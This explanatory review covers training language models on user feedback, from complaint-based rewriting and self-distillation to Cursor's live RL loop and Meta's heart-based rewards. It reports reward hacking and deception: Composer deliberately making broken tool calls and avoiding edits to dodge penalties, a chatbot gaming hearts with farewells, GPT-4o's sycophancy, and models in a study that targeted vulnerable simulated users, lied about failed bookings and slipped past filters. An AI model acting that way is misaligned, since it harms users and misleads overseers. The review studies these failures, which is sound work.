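Training on praise can teach a model the wrong behavior even when the praise is correctly identified. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 user messages that preceded praise, 1,000 that preceded complaints and 1,000 at random from each collection, and scored them with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector. The praised prompts were slightly more toxic. When the researchers read examples, they found that users tended to praise the model for going along with inappropriate requests. Many of the praised prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M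 were attempts to jailbreak the model, or get it to break its safety rules. In WildChat, however, praise tended to follow prompts that were slightly better written than average. The size of the toxicity difference is uncertain because the researchers' method of detecting praise was unreliable.

### Rewriting the reply

A second group of methods uses the content of the complaint. A model receives the request, the first reply and the complaint, and writes a new reply, which in the example would be just "YES". The developer can train a model to imitate the new reply, or train it on both replies with the new one marked as better.

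Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two small models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate GPT-4o-mini's rewrites of replies that had drawn complaints in 20,000 conversations. To see what the complaints contributed, they also trained the models on replies that GPT-4o-mini wrote without seeing the complaint or the first reply. They did this both for requests whose first replies had drawn complaints and for random requests.

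They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, a collection of harder requests from real users. WildBench prompts are on average more than five times as long as those in MT-Bench. GPT-4 scored the answers. The table gives the scores for training on WildChat conversations. Higher scores are better.

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
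|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, answered from scratch | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints, answered from scratch | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, rewritten to satisfy the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Training on answers rewritten with the complaint worked best for both models on the short questions in MT-Bench. On the complex questions in WildBench, it was the worst of the three kinds of training data and left Vicuna below its starting point. The LMSYS conversations produced the same pattern, except that the complaints didn't help Mistral on MT-Bench. For both models and both collections, WildBench scores were lower than with random requests by a statistically significant margin. Training on labels alone, with KTO, had mixed results and lowered Vicuna's WildBench score with either collection.

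Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. What a model learns from complaints may help with easy tasks but not hard ones. Or the training may teach the model to guess at unstated wishes, which is counterproductive when a request already states what the user wants, as many in WildBench do.

### Using a person's history

Jin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, paired the rewritten reply with the original in an approach they call Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). The approach also accounts for differences in what users want. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 36.0% preferred concise replies and 49.9% preferred expansive ones. A language model therefore summarises each user's past conversations in a short description called a persona, which might note that the user likes brief answers.

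Training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It starts from the same formula as InstructGPT's reward model but replaces each score with a measure of how much more likely the reply has become since training began. If $y^+$ is "YES", $y^-$ is "YES, water is wet", $x$ is the conversation so far and $p$ is the persona, training raises the value of

$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x,p)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x,p)}\right]\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

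The term $\pi_\theta(y\mid x,p)$ is the probability that the model in training produces reply $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the original model. The constant $\beta$ controls the strength of the preference. The value rises when "YES" gains probability relative to the longer reply.

A second version of RLHI doesn't need the user to complain. The model writes 64 replies to a request, and an existing reward model scores each one based on the user's persona. The best and worst replies form the preference pair. If the user had asked for one-word answers in earlier conversations, this version could favour "YES" before the user objected to a longer reply.

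Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared its replies with ChatGPT's original ones for 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 judged the replies, with access to each user's earlier conversations. The untrained model beat ChatGPT 32.5% of the time. Training on replies rewritten from scratch raised this to 46.3%, and using the user's feedback in the rewrites raised it to 52.0%. The version based on personas and a reward model reached 51.3%. In a small study with ten people, both versions beat the untrained model in more than 70% of comparisons.

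The feedback mattered much less on general tests. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, the model scored 20.9% before this training. Training on replies rewritten from scratch raised the score to 34.7%, and training on replies rewritten with feedback raised it to 35.2%. The reward-model version scored 77.9% with personas and 77.0% without them. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, rewriting with feedback scored 51.2 and rewriting from scratch scored 50.0, while personas made no difference. So most of the improvement on these tests came from training on better replies to real requests, and very little from users' comments on the first reply.

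The gains also depended heavily on filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded low-quality prompts and replies, as well as rewrites that a reward model scored below the original. In the evaluation based on individual users, training on feedback added 23.4 points with the filter but only 2.5 without it. This suggests that the reward model contributed much of the gain. The difference may also reflect a mismatch in the data. The researchers kept WildChat users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama, so some complaints probably referred to faults that the new replies didn't have.

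RLHI also raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, but with simulated users. These users relied on existing labels from human annotators to point out which step of a mathematical solution was wrong. Few people who ask a chatbot for help with mathematics could find the wrong step themselves.

### Self-distillation

In March 2026, Kleine Buening and colleagues published a method that learns from a user's objection without needing a label or a rewritten reply. A model can often correct itself after reading the objection, so they use the model that has seen it to teach the same model without it. Training one model to match another's output probabilities is called distillation, and this is self-distillation because the teacher and student are the same model.

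The model first produces its reply as usual. The researchers then add the user's next message to the original prompt, with a note to use it as guidance, and calculate how likely the model would now be to write each token of the reply it has already written. For each token they compute

$$A_i=\log\frac{P_i^{\text{after}}}{P_i^{\text{before}}},\qquad P_i^{\text{after}}=\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i}),\qquad P_i^{\text{before}}=\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

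- $x$ is the conversation up to and including the request.
- $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the reply, and $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it.
- $o$ is the user's follow-up.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability for the token, given everything to the right of the bar.

The numerator is the token's probability when the objection is included in the context, and the denominator is its probability when the objection is left out. If the objection makes the token less likely, $A_i$ is negative and training lowers the token's probability in similar situations, whereas if the objection makes the token more likely, training raises that probability.

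In an invented example, the objection raises the probability of starting with "YES" from 0.60 to 0.63 and lowers the probability of continuing with a comma from 0.40 to 0.02. Then $A_i$ is about 0.05 for "YES" and about −3.0 for the comma. Training barely changes the answer and strongly discourages the explanation after it, whereas a negative label would have penalised both.

The full training objective compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the one the model chose:

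$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\,\|\,\bar\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,o,y_{<i})\big)$$

The dot stands for every possible next token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they become more different. The bar over the second $\pi_\theta$ means the teacher stays fixed during each update, so only the model without the objection changes. Training minimises the sum of the divergences over the whole reply. In practice, Kleine Buening and colleagues use $A_i$ for the tokens in the reply as an estimate, which gives the same update on average.

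An irrelevant follow-up should have little effect on training. In one example, a user asks for an email to a colleague and then asks for the product of 27 and 4. The second question hardly changes the probabilities of the words in the email, so the values of $A_i$ are close to zero and the model learns almost nothing. A labelling method would first need to recognise the change of subject.

The main experiment used 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a selection of WildChat conversations that contain signs of feedback. These conversations contained about 50,000 replies with follow-ups. The table shows scores before and after training for two sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba.

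| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 |
| ArenaHard-v2, mathematics and coding | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 |

The larger model improved on everything, mostly by one to three points. The smaller one improved more on general requests but got worse at mathematics and coding. Two versions of another model, Olmo3-7B, gained less. When trained on a random selection of WildChat instead, Qwen3-8B still improved slightly at general requests and following instructions, but its score in mathematics and coding fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

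The gains didn't come from copying the logged replies, which older ChatGPT models had written. When Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to imitate those replies, its AlpacaEval score dropped from 37.9 to 18.9. But the experiment was off-policy, because the replies came from a different model than the one being trained. A company could avoid this by training on its own model's conversations, and might get larger gains.

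Similar methods have spread quickly. The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"* describes a Princeton system that combines good-or-bad labels with self-distillation from short hints, which a second model extracts from users' messages. In a test with a simulated student, eight training steps with the combined method raised a score for matching the student's preferences from 0.17 to 0.76, while each method alone reached only 0.25. Self-distillation alone reached 0.72 after 16 steps, so part of the benefit of combining them was faster learning.

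Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a version in which the hint comes from the company instead of a user. If the coding model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point, then trains the model to match, without the reminder, the probabilities it produces with it. A score for the whole task would hardly change because of a single failed call among hundreds.

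### One user's correction and everyone's default

All these methods can turn one person's preference into a general rule. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Training on that correction could lead the model to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. The researchers had a model judge whether complaints in real conversations should apply to all future users with the same request, and it judged that only 47.9% should. A human annotator agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions.

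In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) propose SLIFT, a system that separates the two kinds of correction. It splits a follow-up into parts and checks each part against the original request. If every fully valid answer to that request must satisfy the part, SLIFT uses self-distillation to make satisfying it the model's default behaviour. "YES or NO only" passes this test because the user had included that instruction in the original request. A vegan recipe is only one of many valid answers to a request for pasta, so SLIFT uses that correction to train a separate add-on, which decides whether the refinement suits a new request. SLIFT does not train on parts that are ambiguous or that raise a new request.

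*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, February 2026) describes UNO, a system that learns from users' follow-ups without changing the main model. UNO converts the follow-ups into written rules, such as "answer yes-or-no questions with one word", and groups similar requests together. It then has the model predict the rules from the requests alone. When the predictions are close to what users asked for, UNO trains an add-on to answer requests of that kind. When they differ widely, it trains a critic to predict users' objections, and the main model uses these predictions to revise its draft.

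This caution is needed because an unexpected rule may be a valuable lesson or plain noise, and the model can't reliably distinguish the two. Wang and colleagues call this the signal-or-noise dilemma. On MemoryBench, which uses simulated users, UNO raised Qwen3-8B's score for short questions with long answers from 74.4 to 77.1, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered it to 70.0. UNO also did best on real conversations from WildChat. But drafting, criticising and revising increased the average response time to between 1.5 and 1.8 times the original.

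### Why the results differ

Liu and colleagues are much less optimistic about follow-ups than the later papers, partly because they set a harder test. They asked whether a complaint adds anything to a fresh answer from a stronger model. Kleine Buening and colleagues mainly asked whether a model improves on its own starting point, which most of the models in Liu and colleagues' experiments also did. Jin and colleagues made both comparisons and, like Liu and colleagues, found that feedback added little to rewriting from scratch on general tests.

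The experiments also differ in ways that favour the later methods. Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B are weaker than Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, and self-distillation depends on the model's ability to understand a complaint. Unlike Jin and colleagues, Liu and colleagues didn't filter their rewrites with a reward model. They also trained their models to imitate every word of a rewritten reply, including changes unrelated to the complaint. With DPO, the model at least learns which of two replies is worse, and Jin and colleagues found that it worked better than imitation on the same data.

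Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the evaluation. They had models revise flawed replies with and without the user's feedback. On 1,000 real examples, Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem 89% of the time with feedback and 70% without it, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed it 53% of the time with feedback and 26% without it. A stronger Gemini model then compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge chose it just 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. The judge seemed to favour stylistic changes over substantive corrections, and it was more likely to miss problems that a similar model had been unable to fix without feedback.

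This is a good explanation for one of Liu and colleagues' results. When their reward model was given only the original LMSYS request, it scored the reply rewritten with feedback higher than the one written from scratch just 19% of the time. When it was also given the complaint, the figure rose to 48%. But the same bias doesn't so easily explain the losses on WildBench, where the trained models answered new requests that nobody had complained about. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models. Their automatic check of whether a revision had fixed the problem also agreed less with human judgments on real conversations (a kappa of 0.24) than on errors they had planted themselves (0.81).

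The scope of the feedback may matter more. If half of all complaints express a personal wish or a new requirement, a reply rewritten to satisfy them is often a worse answer to the original request, and a judge who sees only that request is right to prefer the other reply. This would also explain why feedback helped more in Jin and colleagues' user-level evaluation than on general tests. No experiment has yet varied the model, the filter, the training method and the judge separately, so how much each contributes is unclear.

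### Cursor's live loop

Academic researchers mostly work with old conversations between users and somebody else's model. Cursor can put a new model in front of its customers and train on their reactions the same day. It first did this with Tab, the feature that suggests a programmer's next edit, which handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

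$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward is more complicated and accounts for the size of the suggestion. After training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described a similar loop for Composer, the agent that carries out whole coding tasks. Each cycle took about five hours:

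1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version of Composer, over billions of tokens of use.
2. Cursor converts the responses into rewards. One source of reward is the edits the model makes.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust all the model's parameters and updates them.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse at anything.
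5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users, and the cycle begins again.

Jackson and colleagues say that even with data this fresh, rewards from users are noisy and training needs large batches to make progress. With older data, the model would be more likely to take a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor tested the result with an A/B test, giving different users different versions of Composer 1.5. With the trained version, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response times fell by 10.3%. These improvements are modest, but they would add up over many releases. Cursor doesn't report the underlying rates, the number of users, the margins of error, or how long an edit had to stay in the code to count.

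### Two ways Composer cheated

The loop also produced reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Composer has to call tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally threw away any example with an invalid tool call, so a broken call could never earn a negative reward. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model succeeds at a type of task 20% of the time. A real attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns 0. Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

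In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. This was harder to spot because a good agent should ask when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so there was no point at which asking became worse than editing. Composer's rate of editing fell steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised, though it doesn't explain the change in detail.

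Both cheats depended on an action that carried no penalty. Tab's reward also allows this, since showing no suggestion earns 0, but there it is intended because an unhelpful suggestion interrupts the programmer. When an agent asked to repair a program avoids a penalty without repairing it, the user still needs the repair.

### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since any part of the system that collects data or calculates rewards may contain a loophole. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with than in a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users have work to finish and will notice if it isn't done, so each attempted cheat helps reveal a flaw in the training system.

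A live product records the same event in several ways, such as the reward, the edits that users keep and the complaints that follow, so a cheat that improves one of these may worsen another. Training on real use also means the model can't exploit the flaws of a simulated environment.

However, neither of Cursor's examples shows users stopping a cheat. Users' reactions fed into the reward all along, and Composer still learned to avoid risky edits until Cursor's staff intervened. Simulated training can produce bug reports too. While Cursor was training Composer 2.5 on artificial tasks, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. Cursor found this with automated monitoring tools, so in both settings the company had to be looking for the problem.

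Jackson and colleagues also say that their argument holds only if the reward accurately reflects what users want. Users may accept an edit that is merely good enough. A programmer in a hurry may keep code that works but is hard to maintain, or that contains a security flaw nobody will find for months. Composer usually received its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Training on this feedback discourages mistakes that programmers notice within the hour, but does much less to discourage the others.

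*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) shows that users' reactions can be a very poor training signal when users can't see the result. Kongsilp had small language models do simulated jobs by day and fine-tuned them each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In one set of jobs, simulated customers saw the agent's messages but not the database it was supposed to change. A separate model acting as judge read the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customers had thanked the agent.

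Learning went better in a simulated shop where customers knew whether they had received the right product. For two weeks, four out of five models trained with the best version of the judge stayed close to the performance of models trained on true outcomes, then slowly got worse. An earlier version classified polite resignation as satisfaction, and three of the five models trained with it collapsed after the first night. Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, models that learned from a larger share of failures generally ended up worse (rank correlation −0.81).

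Cursor's models are far larger, and its tests before each release would probably catch a sudden collapse. Programmers can also read and run the code, so they know more about the outcome than Kongsilp's customers did. But as agents take on longer tasks, programmers check less of the work and know less about the outcome. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a complete result. Such feedback would help with faults visible in the finished work, but not with those that appear later.

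Cursor could extend the reward to cover later events, such as a bug fix that replaces code Composer wrote, but waiting for such events conflicts with the need for fresh data. At one release every five hours, a defect that surfaces after three months would come from a version more than 400 releases old. It would also be hard to tell whether the original edit or a later change caused the defect. Having experienced programmers review a sample of accepted edits would be more practical, but it would bring back some of the paid annotation that live feedback was supposed to replace.

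## How training on user ratings can teach a model to please

Cursor's coding agent exploited gaps in a reward based on what programmers did with its work. Ratings have a different weakness, because they record whether someone liked a reply, and people sometimes like replies that are wrong or bad for them. Training on ratings can therefore produce sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Meta has published an unusually detailed account of training a live chatbot on user approval, and OpenAI has described how a similar signal contributed to a release it had to withdraw.

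### Meta's training on hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta turned these hearts into a reward, a method called RLUF.

They chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts better predicted who would keep using the product. People whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% higher odds for the same difference in thumbs-up. These figures account for how much people used the chatbot on the first day. But they don't show that earning hearts keeps users, because people who already like a product may both give more hearts and come back more often.

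Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of replies, so Han and colleagues built a training set of a million examples in which 10% had hearts. Each example contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and a label for whether the reply received a heart. They trained a small Llama 3 classifier on these examples to estimate the probability of a heart. In a test on later conversations, it scored a reply with a heart higher than a reply without one about 85% of the time.

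The classifier's scores are too high to read as live probabilities, because its training set contained far more hearts than real use does. In live use there are 999 replies without a heart for every reply with one. In the training set there were only nine, so each of them stands for 111 real ones. If $q$ is the score and $p$ is the probability in live use, then

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{0.001/0.999}{0.1/0.9}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{1}{111}$$

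A reply that scores 50% has even odds of earning a heart in the training set. In live use its odds are 1 to 111, a probability of about 0.9%, which is roughly nine times the average reply's. Correcting the scores for live use never changes which of two replies scores higher, so a developer can use the raw scores to pick the best of several replies. Anyone who wants to predict how often a reply will earn a heart needs the corrected scores.

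The researchers then trained the much larger Llama 3 70B with three reward models. Two predicted paid annotators' judgments of helpfulness and safety, and the third was the heart classifier. For each prompt the model wrote four replies, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely. The researchers trained three versions, with the weight on hearts set to 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. Meta gave the versions to different users, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

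| | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts in live use | (baseline) | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average score from the heart classifier | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in testing | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gains look smaller in absolute terms. An increase of 28% means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The 95% confidence interval for the 9.7% increase runs from under 1% to almost 19%, and is probably too narrow because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, when one enthusiastic user can give many hearts.

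They report the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little here because the zero point of such a score is arbitrary. If the scores follow the formula given earlier for InstructGPT's reward model, annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time for the drop of 0.25, and about 52% of the time for the drop of 0.07. The cause of the losses is unclear. Hearts and helpfulness generally rose together in Meta's data, so the model may have become less helpful because it was learning three things at once instead of two. Hearts and safety, however, tended to conflict, and the classifier marked down some justified refusals.

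### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

Training on hearts mainly changed the chatbot's tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though they didn't get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Replies from both versions trained on hearts also contained about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline's. In one example, a user says their day is going badly. The baseline's reply ends with a question about what is on the user's mind, while the reply the classifier preferred ends with encouragement and a list of resources.

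People often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The classifier had correctly learned this correlation, but a farewell in the middle of a conversation doesn't make the reply better. The version with the highest weight on hearts repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

Han and colleagues list the version with the 0.1 weight as free of visible reward hacking. This seems too lenient, since it produced "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline. In one of their examples, its reply to a greeting was "It was nice chatting with you."

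Before this training, the researchers checked whether the classifier could predict what users would do. They used it to score ten earlier models' replies to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the average scores with changes in the rate of hearts in live tests. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. None of these models had trained directly on hearts, so the result is weaker evidence about a model that is learning to raise its score. In the two versions trained on hearts, the average score rose by 18% and 33%, somewhat more than the rate of hearts did, although chance could explain the difference.

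The classifier forecast hearts almost perfectly, but it was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones. Han and colleagues thought it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

### How training enlarges a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a reward learned from people's preferences makes a model more sycophantic. Suppose a user's message contains a false belief, and the model agrees with it with probability $a$ and corrects it otherwise. In an idealised version of reinforcement learning, training multiplies the probability of each reply by $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the reply's reward and $\lambda$ measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If $W_{\text{agree}}$ and $W_{\text{correct}}$ are the average multipliers for replies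 that agree and replies that correct, the new probability of agreeing is

$$a'=\frac{a\,W_{\text{agree}}}{a\,W_{\text{agree}}+(1-a)\,W_{\text{correct}}}$$

Sycophancy rises whenever $W_{\text{agree}}$ is the larger multiplier, even if raters prefer agreement only slightly, because training applies that preference to every reply. For instance, if a model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time, and the multiplier is 2 for agreeing and 1 for correcting, it agrees 46% of the time after training. If training pushes twice as hard and all replies of each kind have the same reward, the multiplier for agreeing becomes 4 and the model agrees 63% of the time. With the original multipliers, a model that was sure of its facts and agreed only 1% of the time would agree about 2% of the time after training.

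Rewards usually vary within each kind of reply, so when $\lambda$ is large, a few replies with very high rewards dominate the average multiplier. Even if corrections receive higher rewards than agreement on average, hard training can still increase sycophancy if the highest rewards go to a handful of flattering replies. A developer who trains lightly on a new reward and sees no harm therefore can't be sure that longer training will be harmless.

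According to this analysis, optimisation enlarges a bias that is already in the reward model, which learns to favour agreement if the people giving feedback favour it. Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this problem arose in an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

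Tests before the release mostly looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some had concerns about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for a while but had no release test for it. The company weighed the testers' concerns against the good results and released the new version.

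The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

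OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account published on 2 May, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, and that memory can sometimes make sycophancy worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment. Neither statement reports a test with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal removed, so the episode doesn't show how much of the problem came from ratings.

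OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release even when the A/B tests look good. It also said it would test specifically for sycophancy, give testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first statement, it had promised to revise how it collects and uses feedback so as to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

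OpenAI has since reported progress in reducing sycophancy. For GPT-5, it scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that on a fixed set of test messages, where lower scores are better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early live tests, the standard model gave sycophantic replies less often than GPT-4o did, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

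These are large improvements over the version of GPT-4o that remained after the rollback, not the one OpenAI withdrew. However, OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do well on this kind of score, so the improvement on the fixed test is partly to be expected. The live figures are better evidence, though they too cover only what OpenAI counts as sycophancy. Training with a scorer that detects gushing praise but misses selective agreement would not reduce selective agreement.

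OpenAI still uses user feedback in training. GPT-5 includes a router, which chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model to answer each request. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals that include how often users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. Training a router is a narrower use of feedback than shaping how the model behaves overall. The discussion of sycophancy in GPT-5's system card doesn't explain what happened to the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or to the promised measure of long-term satisfaction.

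For an October 2025 update, more than 170 mental health experts, rather than users' ratings, helped OpenAI define a good reply to people in distress. OpenAI reported 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of its desired behaviour.

### Models that targeted the easiest users

The April update changed ChatGPT's default behaviour, and OpenAI noticed within days. A model that manipulates only a few people would be much harder to spot. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed that training on ratings could produce such a model. The users were simulated and the models are now old and small, so the study is evidence that this can happen, but not of how often it does.

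The researchers mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that had already had safety training. It talked to simulated users, they rated its replies, and the researchers trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations with KTO. Then they repeated the cycle with the new version. Conversations took place in four settings:

- In therapy-like chats, users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour, such as drug use or theft.
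- In a booking service, the booking tool failed, but users could only see what the chatbot told them.
- Some users asked for advice about trying something risky for the first time.
- Others asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

At first, all the users gave ratings that rewarded bad behaviour. Within a few cycles, the model was encouraging drug use and telling people that failed bookings had gone through. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

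Not everyone seeking help with an addiction wants encouragement to continue, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding such replies. Descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while descriptions of the other users implied independence. The model learned to encourage the 2% to continue and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could also do this when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

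Targeting vulnerable users raises the model's average rating because it doesn't lower the ratings from the other 98%. The formula from Shapira and colleagues applies to each prompt separately, so agreement can become much more likely for one kind of user without changing for the rest. Even if the model misbehaved every time with the vulnerable group, only 2% of its conversations would be harmful. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as before training.

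Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to add ordinary safety examples to every training cycle. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the model remained almost as harmful in the therapy setting. But its scores on the standard tests improved, which could have convinced a developer that the problem was solved.

They also had GPT-4o-mini look for harmful conversations and remove them before training. They tried giving it general instructions, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently best. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such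 weather. The filter often missed this. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most of the harmful examples, but the model still learned from borderline cases the filter had accepted.

A stronger filter would probably recognise more of these tactics today. Real people are also less consistent than simulated users prompted to approve of harmful advice. But a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has more clues about what each user will approve of. Williams and colleagues ran no trial with real users, partly because training a model on vulnerable people's approval would raise ethical problems.

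### How real people rate these replies

Anthropic's records show what some real users approve of. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They define a conversation as disempowering if it makes the user's beliefs less accurate, or leads the user to judgments or actions that don't fit their own values. They mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, since a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe form, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Typical cases included Claude confirming a user's belief that they were under surveillance, or writing one romantic message after another for a user to send.

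The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This was true of all three forms of disempowerment (beliefs, judgments and actions) and consistent across subjects.

When there were signs that harm had already happened, ratings depended on the kind of harm. If users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, ratings were still above average. If they had acted on Claude's advice or judgment in a way that didn't fit their values, ratings were well below average, and they often expressed regret. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude later wrote "it wasn't me". People can apparently rate bad advice down once they have seen its effects, but someone who still holds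 a false belief has no reason to give a thumbs-down.

These figures can't show that people preferred the harmful part of a conversation. Each rating applied to the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. The sample includes only people who chose to rate, and those who rely heavily on Claude may be more grateful for its help in general.

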